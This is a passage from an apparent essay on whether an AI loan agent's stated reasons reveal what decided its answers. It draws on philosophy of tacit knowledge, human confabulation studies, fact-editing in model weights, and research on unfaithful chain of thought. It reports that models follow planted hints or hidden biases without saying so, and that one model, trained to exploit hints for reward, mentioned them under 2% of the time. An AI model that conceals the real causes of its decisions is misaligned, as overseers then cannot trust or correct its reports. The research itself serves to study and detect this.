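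That objection does not apply to the loan agent, which is a machine, but Fodor's argument has another problem. The agent's program tells a computer to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and the same program would run a network that favoured seasonal workers. The two networks would have different weights, which are not instructions that anyone wrote, so an engineer could translate every line of the code into English without learning why A was unsuccessful.

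### The intellectualist reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in "Knowing How" (2001), defended intellectualism, the view Ryle attacked, which holds that know-how is a form of knowing-that. They began from the way we talk about knowledge. To know where the station is, you must know of some place that the station is there. Similarly, they said, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know of some way of riding that it is a way for you to ride. They also rejected a step in Ryle's regress. Someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door can act on that knowledge simply by turning the knob, without first considering a proposition as a separate act.

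But you could watch a cyclist, know that what she is doing is a way for you to ride, and still fall off when you try. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that a person who knows how to ride grasps this way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do and not merely to observe. Critics have replied that grasping it in this way is just having the ability that Ryle identified with knowing how.

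The two views have fairly similar consequences for an overseer. If Ryle is right, the officer should examine the agent as an instructor examines a learner driver, by setting it varied tasks and watching the results. Asking for reasons would test its separate skill at giving reasons. If Stanley and Williamson are right, there is a claim behind the agent's performance, and it makes sense to ask for it. But the agent might be able to convey that claim only by deciding more cases and adding, in effect, "this is the way to do it". The officer might learn something from these examples, as Polanyi thought an apprentice learns from a master, but she still would not have a stated claim to dispute.

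The views do differ over what has gone wrong when the agent lends badly. An intellectualist can say it has a false belief about how to lend, and can look for evidence against that belief. A follower of Ryle would say it has a bad habit. On either view, the lasting remedy may be retraining, because the belief or habit is in the weights, which conversation does not alter.

### Reasons supplied without access

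Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people readily explain their own choices even when they seem to have no access to the causes. In one study, disguised as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when the interviewers asked directly.

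Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, not by remembering how they made it. Someone might plausibly like a stocking for its knit or sheerness, but not for its place on a table. People can therefore be right about themselves when the real cause happens to be plausible, but the theory predicts that they will do no better than an outsider who has heard only a description of the situation.

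Nisbett and Bellows tested this in an experiment similar to the loan case. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and rated her. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such details would influence them. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

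| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers reported accurately only on intelligence, where everyone shares clear ideas about what should count, and the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). On the other ratings, the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses far better than they matched the truth. Each correlation seems to rest on only five details, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is striking. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same test applies to the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper, since any physicist could have guessed most of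 them.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions of those influences proved no better than their subjects' reports. Some subjects may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also do not rule out accurate reports under other conditions, such as when people are trained or are interrupted in the middle of a decision.

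Later critics have focused on the stockings. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position itself may not have caused the shoppers' choices. Shoppers may have compared the pairs one by one from left to right. If so, the order of comparison mattered, and they were not simply wrong to deny that position affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that people might be holding off on the first items they saw, as they do when shopping around. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence in this field, but reply that Newell and Shanks understate how much of the evidence supports unconscious influences.

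*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this account, a shopper could be aware of the process without knowing what caused her decision, so her mistake about position does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it would not help a loan officer, who is asking about causes. The position effect also varies. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* reports that some later studies found that people preferred items at the edge of a display, and others that people avoided them.

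The broader finding also held in a later experiment. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes covertly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. According to a University of Central Florida textbook chapter, *Thinking and Intelligence*, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at once and mentioned about another 10% afterwards. In most of the remaining cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Those reasons could not have produced the original choice, even if, as some philosophers think, the participants' preference had by then changed without their noticing and the reasons fitted the new preference.

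This is confabulation. Under Coltheart and Turner's definition, quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, someone who has no access to the answer but guesses it correctly is also confabulating. The readers who correctly explained their intelligence ratings may therefore have been confabulating too.

These findings are about people, and a language model may produce its explanations differently. But it has learned from many texts in which people explain decisions, so it can easily offer plausible causes. If the officer asks why the agent rejected A, it may cite the debt ratio. A banker who had seen only the file and the decision would very likely have cited the debt ratio too, and would have been wrong about the agent. If so, by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the agent's answer is no evidence that it has any access to its own reasons.

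## When a premise can be said to be in the weights

If the agent's explanation is no evidence of the premise it used, the officer might try to infer the premise from the agent's decisions. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a problem for this approach in 1970. He was responding to Noam Chomsky, who had explained how people speak by attributing to them tacit knowledge of grammatical rules. Many sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, and Quine asked how we can tell which set guides her if she does not explicitly represent any of them.

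In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding describes an image recognition network that labelled pictures of horses correctly by relying on a watermark, which appeared in every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so a rule about horses and a rule about watermarks fitted the test results equally well. Nobody noticed the problem until researchers looked more closely.

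Further tests can distinguish between two particular rules. For example, the loan officer could submit a file that describes summer work without using the word "seasonal". But other rules will fit the new results too, and even a rule that survives every test describes what the agent does without explaining why.

### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies answered Quine's challenge by looking inside the system. In "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990), he placed tacit knowledge between storing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. The expert system Cyc, for instance, stores rules explicitly, as statements that its programmers put in a database and that it can look up to answer a question. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces that behaviour. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule has no written rule to look up, but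 the rule describes a structure inside the system that causes its behaviour.

Davies set three conditions, which Budding explains as follows:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Language models meet this condition easily, because they take in and produce words.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must be at work in all of them. In Davies's words, it "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions".
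- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with a shared meaning must also have some physical property in common, and this property must be what engages the shared mechanism. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

Budding illustrates the conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks and has only two possible outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". It gets every sentence right, but two different designs could produce the same outputs. The network could use one mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate, or it could memorise each sentence separately with its answer.

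An experimenter with access to the network's internals can tell them apart by changing one component. For example, she could change the component that produces "Paris" for the first sentence in the table so that it produces "Berlin".

| Sentence to complete | Before | After, with a shared mechanism | After, with memorised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in … | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
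| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of … | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

The second row distinguishes the designs. If one mechanism handles all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, they all change together, whereas if the network has memorised them, only the altered one changes. The third row shows how far the premise extends. If the Sacré Coeur had also moved to Berlin, the mechanism would have covered more than the Eiffel Tower, perhaps all the landmarks in Paris.

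A reasonable answer to Quine is that a system follows the rule that matches how its internal causes are grouped. Several rules may fit its behaviour, but some of them will predict the wrong results when an experimenter intervenes on those causes.

### Davies's doubt about neural networks

Davies himself denied that typical neural networks could meet all three conditions. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activations spread over many units, and the pattern varies with the context. For example, it may represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". No single property then belongs to every input about coffee. Davies argued that without such a property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles all these inputs, so the network also lacks causal systematicity.

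Budding replies that he asked for too much. Language models turn each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If we treat the lists as positions in space, inputs about coffee lie close together without being identical. She proposes that this closeness is enough to satisfy the third condition if it leads the model to process similar inputs in the same way.

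Much of the argument depends on that proviso, because two inputs can be similar and still be treated differently. Under a strict debt-ratio limit of 40%, for example, loan files at 39.9% and 40.1% would get different results. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical paths through a model. Her evidence that they share a mechanism is indirect and comes from experiments in which researchers changed a fact inside a model and checked which of its answers changed.

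### Finding and rewriting a fact

Her main example is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a study of early language models. Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model holds a fact, using a method they called causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Their model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which fell to 0.001 when they added random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". An experimenter then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at a different point in the network. Points where this brings "Seattle" back evidently carried the information. For the facts that Meng and colleagues traced, many of these points were in middle-layer components called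 MLP modules.

Meng's team then tried to rewrite facts with a method called ROME, which alters the weights of one such module. If W is the module's table of weights, the edited table is

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are two lists of numbers. When an input x arrives, the module's output changes from Wx to Wx + (v·x)u. The number v·x is large when x resembles v and small when it does not. If v matches the model's representation of the Eiffel Tower, and u pushes the answer towards Rome, the edit should move the Eiffel Tower to Rome and leave other landmarks where they are.

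Meng and colleagues held that a model knows a fact, rather than repeating words by rote, if the fact carries over to new contexts. They therefore checked whether an edit also changed the answers to paraphrases and left answers about similar subjects unchanged. They tested 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Ordinary further training on the new fact always changed the target answer in GPT-J, but also corrupted nearly 90% of the answers about similar subjects. ROME did well on both tests. Budding concludes that the modules behave largely like Davies's common causes, though she calls the evidence preliminary because neither score was perfect.

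Hase and colleagues checked whether edits work best where causal tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it at several layers in turn. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside the layers researchers usually edit, but the edits still worked. At every layer except the last, the editing method ROME achieved, on average, more than 96% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

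Meng and colleagues reported a strong correlation between tracing results and editing success, but they averaged over many facts. The correlation disappeared when Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact, and it hardly returned when they tried other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". On their reading, tracing shows where information travels during a run, not where an engineer can best change the answer.

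Budding takes this as a warning that tracing may miss the common cause she is looking for. It also weakens the evidence from the edits. In the toy network, the experimenter changes a mechanism that was already there, whereas ROME writes a new association into the weights and can apparently do so in a layer that did not hold the old one. If a model had memorised fifty separate sentences about the Eiffel Tower, such an edit might still change all fifty answers, because it overrides whatever produced them. The test paraphrases also keep the subject's exact name, so an edit that responds to the name can easily affect them all. The results do suggest that paraphrases produce similar activations at the edited layer, which is good evidence for Budding's weaker third condition but poorer evidence that the unedited model had a common cause.

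Later work on editing has not removed this problem. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how investigators can use the simple mathematical form of a ROME edit to identify the altered layer and the kind of fact that changed, such as a location. So investigators can find some premises by inspecting weights, at least when somebody inserted them with a known tool. A premise the loan agent picked up in training would be harder to find, because training would have produced it through many small changes mixed with everything else the agent was learning.

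*CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements, which are closer than facts to a lender's view of seasonal work. Its main experiments used GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. When applying ROME, the researchers edited a default layer and skipped causal tracing. That is sensible if the aim is to change a judgement, given what Hase and colleagues found. But a successful edit would not show where the model stored its original judgement, or whether it stored it in one place.

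### If nothing in the network corresponds to one belief

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that the search for a single premise may be misguided. They begin with how we ordinarily talk about beliefs. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He infers that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. This assumes that beliefs are separate states, each with its own meaning, and that one can be active while another is inactive.

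They then trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", as true or false. The network had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. It learned all sixteen statements and got some new ones right, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". But no part of it stood for any one statement. Every answer involved many of the weights, and each weight helped with many statements. When they trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added belief.

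They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular belief played a part in an answer from a network like this. If human memory works the same way, they say, there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they do not try to show that it does work this way.

The argument could apply to the loan agent. Suppose A's file also shows gaps between addresses, and the agent tends to mark people down for these as well as for seasonal work. The officer asks which premise it used. She can still find out which factor mattered by deleting each from the file in turn. But if the agent's tendencies are as entangled as the small network's, there may be no further fact about which premise it used.

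One of several objections Ramsey and colleagues discuss is that the network might store its beliefs separately in some way that is hard to see, as a computer stores the parts of a sentence at scattered addresses. They concede that they cannot rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to show that it is likely. Fact editing provides some evidence that it is. One of their own marks of a separate belief is that a person can lose it alone, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. An edit that changes where a model places the Eiffel Tower and disturbs little else looks similar. Still, an engineer may be able to insert a separate belief into a model whose other beliefs are entangled.

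Another objection is that a belief is the pattern of activations that a statement produces. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than activations. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. An objector could instead say that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the dispositions behind different patterns can't be separated in their network.

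This reply applies directly to standing premises, which are lasting dispositions, but whether it holds depends on the network. When four middle units handle sixteen statements, the same units almost inevitably serve many of them. A large language model has far more room to keep its dispositions separate, although Budding notes that units in large networks also often take part in several unrelated processes. Where dispositions are separate, activations can help show which one was at work on a given occasion. In the Dallas example, replacing the pattern for Texas changed the model's answer, so there was a fact about whether that step mattered in that run. Experiments on the agent would have to settle whether the same is true of seasonal work, and the result may differ between premises.

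Philosophers have also questioned whether entangled weights imply an absence of beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which don't cease to exist because a science doesn't use the concept of middle-sized objects. Talk of an agent's premises may similarly be useful and true at its own level. The officer could accept this and still worry that, if the premise about seasonal work is not separate from the others, trying to remove it may change decisions she was happy with.

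### What would show that the loan agent holds a premise

Suppose a developer suspects that the agent holds this standing premise: seasonal work counts against an applicant with high debt, because the income stops in winter. The agent's inputs and outputs have meanings, so Davies's first condition is met. The developer needs evidence for the other two, and should first test whether the agent's behaviour fits this premise better than rival premises. The table gives the recommendation that each premise predicts for files that otherwise match A's.

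| Change to A's file | Income stops in winter | Seasonal workers overstate their earnings | The word "seasonal" counts against an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal job, salary spread evenly over the year | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Seasonal job, earnings confirmed by tax records | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| "Fruit picker, June to September", without the word "seasonal" | Reject | Reject | Approve |
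| Permanent job, and a hobby of "seasonal cooking" | Approve | Approve | Reject |

If the results match the first column across many such files, the agent at least conforms to the premise about winter income. To go further, the developer would look for activations that these files share and the files of permanent workers lack. She would then find a mechanism that responds to those activations and weaken it. If that mechanism is the common cause, the agent should approve applicants whose income stops in winter and still reject those it had rejected for missing repayments. She should run this test on files she did not use to find the mechanism.

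The work of Hase and colleagues suggests two precautions. The developer should weaken the existing mechanism rather than insert a new rule, which might simply override the old one. She should also make changes of the same size elsewhere in the network. If those changes work just as well, she has learned how to alter the agent's decisions but has not located the premise.

The results will rarely be clean. Budding notes that a fully systematic network would score 100% both for changing everything it should and for leaving everything else alone. Reporting the figures would be more honest than just announcing that the agent holds the premise. If weakening the mechanism reversed 46 of 50 winter-income decisions and 3 of 200 others, for example, that claim would be a fair summary. If each type of seasonal job needed its own intervention, the agent would have several narrower premises, perhaps one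 about farm work and another about ski resorts. If every intervention also disturbed decisions about permanent workers, the agent would be more like the network that Ramsey and colleagues built, and the officer would do better to describe its overall pattern of decisions.

None of this evidence depends on what the agent says. The agent might hold the premise and deny it, or describe it accurately without having access to it. It might also fail to apply the premise outside loan screening. Budding notes that philosophers have hesitated to call tacit knowledge a kind of belief partly because a belief is available for many purposes, while tacit knowledge may work only in one kind of task. An agent could tell the officer in conversation that seasonal workers make good borrowers and still mark them down in every file.

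A bank that rents its agent from another company can usually run only the behavioural tests. These can show that the agent conforms to a premise, which may be enough to predict the agent's next decisions. The bank would need the developer's help to claim that the premise is in the weights.

### Hard to describe, or impossible to describe

The developer in this example starts with a premise in plain English. Budding distinguishes two ways a premise might be harder to state. A network may have learned a rule that people can describe, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, but researchers need special tools and a good deal of interpretation to find it in the weights. Budding calls such knowledge tacit in an epistemic sense, because the obstacle is what we can find out. Knowledge is tacit in a metaphysical sense if a structure guides the system's behaviour but cannot be described in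 terms of meaning, even in principle. The distinction resembles the one between the weak and strong readings of Polanyi's "unspecifiable".

The premise about winter income would be tacit only in the epistemic sense. The combination of pay dates, address gaps and turns of phrase that matches no category bankers use is more likely to be tacit in the metaphysical sense. But Budding adds that even this sense depends partly on who is describing the structure, because something that can't be described in everyday language may have a description in scientific or technical terms. A labour economist, for instance, might recognise the combination as typical of people who follow short contracts from town to town.

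Showing that a structure has no possible description would therefore be very hard, because it would mean ruling out every vocabulary, including those that nobody has invented yet. When researchers fail to describe a structure, they have shown that it is hard to describe with the concepts they tried.

Davies's conditions do not require the common cause to have a meaning that people can grasp, so a developer could in principle establish that one mechanism handles a group of files without being able to say what it responds to. But a process is causally systematic only relative to some pattern in the inputs and outputs, and to test for it, the developer needs to know which files belong to the pattern. She chose the files about winter income because she understood the premise. For a structure she cannot describe, she would have to start by changing the mechanism and then see which decisions changed.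 This might give her a reliable list of affected applicants but no claim to put to the loan officer.

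## Causes of an answer that the chain of thought leaves out

Most of the evidence that chains of thought leave out causes of an answer comes from counterfactual tests. Researchers change one feature of the input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the model's text cites that feature as a reason. They have done this with thousands of inputs, and the loan officer does it by hand when she deletes the sentence about seasonal work and runs A's file again.

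### Planted hints

In the early studies, researchers deliberately introduced the factor that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Like the shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings, the models never mentioned position, and instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

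Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six types of hint to exam questions, including a suggested answer, an answer hidden in the file's metadata and one that the model had supposedly obtained improperly. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models did not omit it simply for lack of space. When Chen's team trained a model in a way that led it to exploit such hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

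These rates are low, but older models without such training did worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared both types on seven kinds of cue. They used an F1 score, which a model can't raise simply by mentioning every cue, including those that didn't affect its answer. Depending on the cue, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 to 61 out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 to 9.

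Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight models. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Such figures depend partly on the scoring method. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

All of these studies examine what a model does with a clue that an experimenter added to a quiz. The sentence about seasonal work was in A's file because A's work is seasonal, not because someone was testing the model.

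### Influences that nobody planted

*Biases in the Blind Spot* looks for factors of this ordinary kind. Arcuschin and colleagues call a feature an *unverbalised bias* if changing it shifts the model's decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, and the model cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift. They leave it to the user to judge whether the shift is unfair, or even unreasonable.

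Their program first sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar files and shows a language model three files from each group. That model, which sees none of the decisions, suggests features that might matter. For each feature, it also writes instructions for making the feature more prominent in a file and for removing it. The program then makes two versions of each file and asks the model under study to decide on both.

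Suppose the bank ran this test on the loan agent with 1,000 files, each in two versions, one with a sentence about seasonal work and one without. The counts below are invented.

| | Approved with the sentence | Rejected with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved without it** | 600 | 60 |
| **Rejected without it** | 20 | 320 |

The 920 files that got the same decision twice carry no information about the direction of any effect. The evidence lies in the other 80. A model's answers vary a little from run to run, so some decisions would flip even if the sentence had no influence, but about as many should flip each way. Here, 60 applicants lost their approval when the sentence was added and only 20 gained one. McNemar's test measures how lopsided this is:

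(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

If flips in either direction were equally likely, a value this large would turn up less than once in 10,000 trials. The effect size is 4 percentage points, the difference between approval rates of 66% and 62%. Testing many features will produce a few lopsided results by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of features. With 50 features, the threshold would be 0.1%, and this result falls well below it.

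The program then checks the agent's explanations for the 80 files. If either explanation cites seasonal work in 12 of the pairs, the rate is 15%, and the program reports an unverbalised bias. If the count is 32, the rate is 40%, and the program drops the feature because an overseer reading the explanations would see it.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models, all now superseded, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 inputs), approve loans (2,500) and admit students (1,500). In the loan task, adding a sentence that said the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The program excluded religion for the other six models because they cited it too often. Religion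 can therefore be put into words as a reason for a loan decision, so there must be some other explanation for why Claude usually left it out.

Most of the biases they found concerned gender, race or ethnicity, and these consistently favoured women and minority groups. Others were less predictable, such as both versions of Gemma 3 favouring loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and QwQ-32B preferring job candidates who spoke Spanish although the job description listed no language requirement. QwQ-32B had been trained to reason at length, but in the loan task it had as many unverbalised biases as a sibling model without that training. The gain that Chua and Evans saw with planted cues may therefore not carry over to influences that arise on their own.

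To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model hidden preferences through its instructions. The program detected 85% of them and correctly excluded every preference that the model stated openly. The language model that judged whether a text cited a feature agreed with human readers 84% of the time. It tended to err towards counting a feature as cited, which would make the program miss some unverbalised biases but seldom report a false one. The edited files are a weaker point because an edit meant to change one feature can change others. A quality check threw out 42% of the suggested features, but some flawed edits probably survived.

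The test shows that seasonal work reduces approvals among the bank's applicants, but the officer can't use it to determine whether seasonal work affected the decision about A. In the invented table, 20 decisions flipped against the trend, presumably by chance, and about 20 of the 60 may also have flipped by chance.

### What the model wrote before its answer

The bank might show the officer only the agent's final answer, without its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used data from the same 12 models and six hints, and took 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. He searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

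| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The results varied widely by model and also depended on the type of hint. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of the words, although 93.0% of its chains of thought did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared only in the chain of thought in 19.6% of cases. When a model followed a professor's suggestion, both the chain of thought and the final answer usually mentioned it, but when a model followed its own supposed earlier answer, the final answer usually left this out.

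Word-matching is crude, and the 55.4% could be off in either direction. Young points out that it misses paraphrases. It can also produce false matches, because his list includes "pattern", "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning about something else. He also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, so he must have included some that the model would have given without it.

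Even a much smaller figure would matter to an overseer who sees only final answers. A model that has just written about a hint in its chain of thought has access to it, so leaving it out of the answer is omission or withholding, not inaccessibility. Better candidates for inaccessible influences are among the 11.8% of cases with no trace of the hint in either the chain of thought or the answer. These were most common with visual patterns, at 38%, though Young had only 186 cases of that type.

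### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many supposedly unfaithful explanations are only incomplete, devised a test of this. If a model omits a hint merely because a short text has to be selective, it should mention the hint on some other attempt. They therefore had each model answer the same hinted question 128 times and kept the attempts that ended in the hinted answer. If n attempts remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one mention is

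faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 10 of 100 attempts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is about 84%. If none mention it, the value is zero for every k.

When a hint was worded as a Stanford professor's opinion, a small Gemma model's rate of acknowledging it rose from a low level with one attempt to nearly 90% with 16. The rates for two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 50%. The rates barely changed for two other hints, one that put the answer in metadata and one that marked it with the same black squares used for correct options in the worked examples. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models are more likely to acknowledge a person's recommendation than metadata or typographical marks because training has made them sensitive to people's opinions.

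The rising curve is good evidence that the professor's hint was available to the model on at least some attempts, but weaker evidence about the attempts that didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the model may be faithful only occasionally, and that repeated sampling may pick out those occasions. They reply that random faithfulness would make the curves for all hints grow in a similar way. That would hold if models mentioned each hint about equally often. But a hint mentioned in one attempt in a thousand has a faithful@16 of only 1.6%, which would look flat on their graph. Different rates of mention alone could therefore explain the different shapes.

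Their software judge's errors add some doubt. When they checked it by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Sampling many times also creates more chances for false reports, although the flat curves suggest this didn't happen often with the other two hints.

Barez and colleagues take the opposite side. They agree that an explanation need not list every computation, but they count it as faithful only if it discloses all the critical causes. By that standard, an explanation that leaves out the hint that decided the answer is unfaithful, even if everything else in it is true. The two camps agree on most of the facts. The stricter standard is more useful to the officer because she wants to know what decided A's case. Zaman and Srivastava's distinction still helps her choose what to do next. If the agent only left the factor out, she can ask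 it to explain the decision sixteen times.

### How a factor can work through a text that never names it

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a chain of thought that omits the real cause of an answer can still help produce that answer. They took cases where a hint had changed the model's answer but the chain of thought did not mention the hint. They then combined the questions and chains of thought in different ways and measured how likely the model was to give the hinted answer each time. The percentages in this table are invented to show the method.

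| Question | Chain of thought | Chance of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 45% |

In the second row, the text comes from a run without the hint, so the hint can only affect the answer directly, and it adds 20 points. In the third row, the question no longer contains the hint, so the 35-point effect must come through the text. Statisticians call the first the natural direct effect, the second the natural indirect effect, and the procedure causal mediation analysis.

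With the professor's hint, the effect through the text was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger than the effect through the text, but with the black squares it was generally smaller. With the metadata hint, however, the chains of thought of one larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely, as if they contained arguments against it.

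*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from prompt to text to answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut straight from prompt to answer. The black squares influenced the answer mainly through the text, but the text did not mention them, so an overseer can't be satisfied with a path through the text.

The loan memo could work in the same way. The agent sees that A's work is seasonal and writes that 41% is too high, though for B it wrote that a good record made up for it. It then rejects A, partly because of that line. If the officer pasted the line into the file of an applicant with a permanent job, the agent might reject that applicant too. In that case, the stated reason affects the decision, but the agent wrote it only because A's work is seasonal.

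### Habit or lack of access

The flat curves for metadata and black squares could mean that these premises are inaccessible to the model. A model that consistently follows the squares but never writes about them may have no information about their influence when it composes its reasons. Or it might have that information but rarely use it, because the human texts it learned from seldom explain an answer by pointing to marks on the page.

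Some results suggest that models omit hints out of habit rather than because they cannot report them. Qwen-3-32B mentioned both kinds of hint more often as the number of attempts grew, so at least one model can put them into words. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A learned sense of what deserves comment explains this difference more plausibly than a lack of access, since it is hard to see why a model would have access to the influence of harmful hints but not of helpful ones.

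The clearest comparison comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on divisive issues, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with material that revealed the user's leanings. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. Among answers that followed the user's leanings, every model's chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the material came through a tool. The gap was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another.

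This bears directly on agents, which get much of their information through tools. The loan agent would probably receive A's file that way.

The models understood the material. When Gema and colleagues showed it to 11 of them and asked which side the person favoured, each was right more than 80% of the time. But a model can understand a cue without having access to the cue's influence on its answer, just as a shopper can see which stockings are on the right without knowing that their position affected her choice.

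Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source. The gap between the two routes narrowed for seven of the 15 models, but for at least one family this was mostly because the models became less open about material in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had no consistent effect. We might expect an instruction to break a mere habit of leaving information out, but habits can survive instructions, so these results don't establish that the models lack access to what they leave out.

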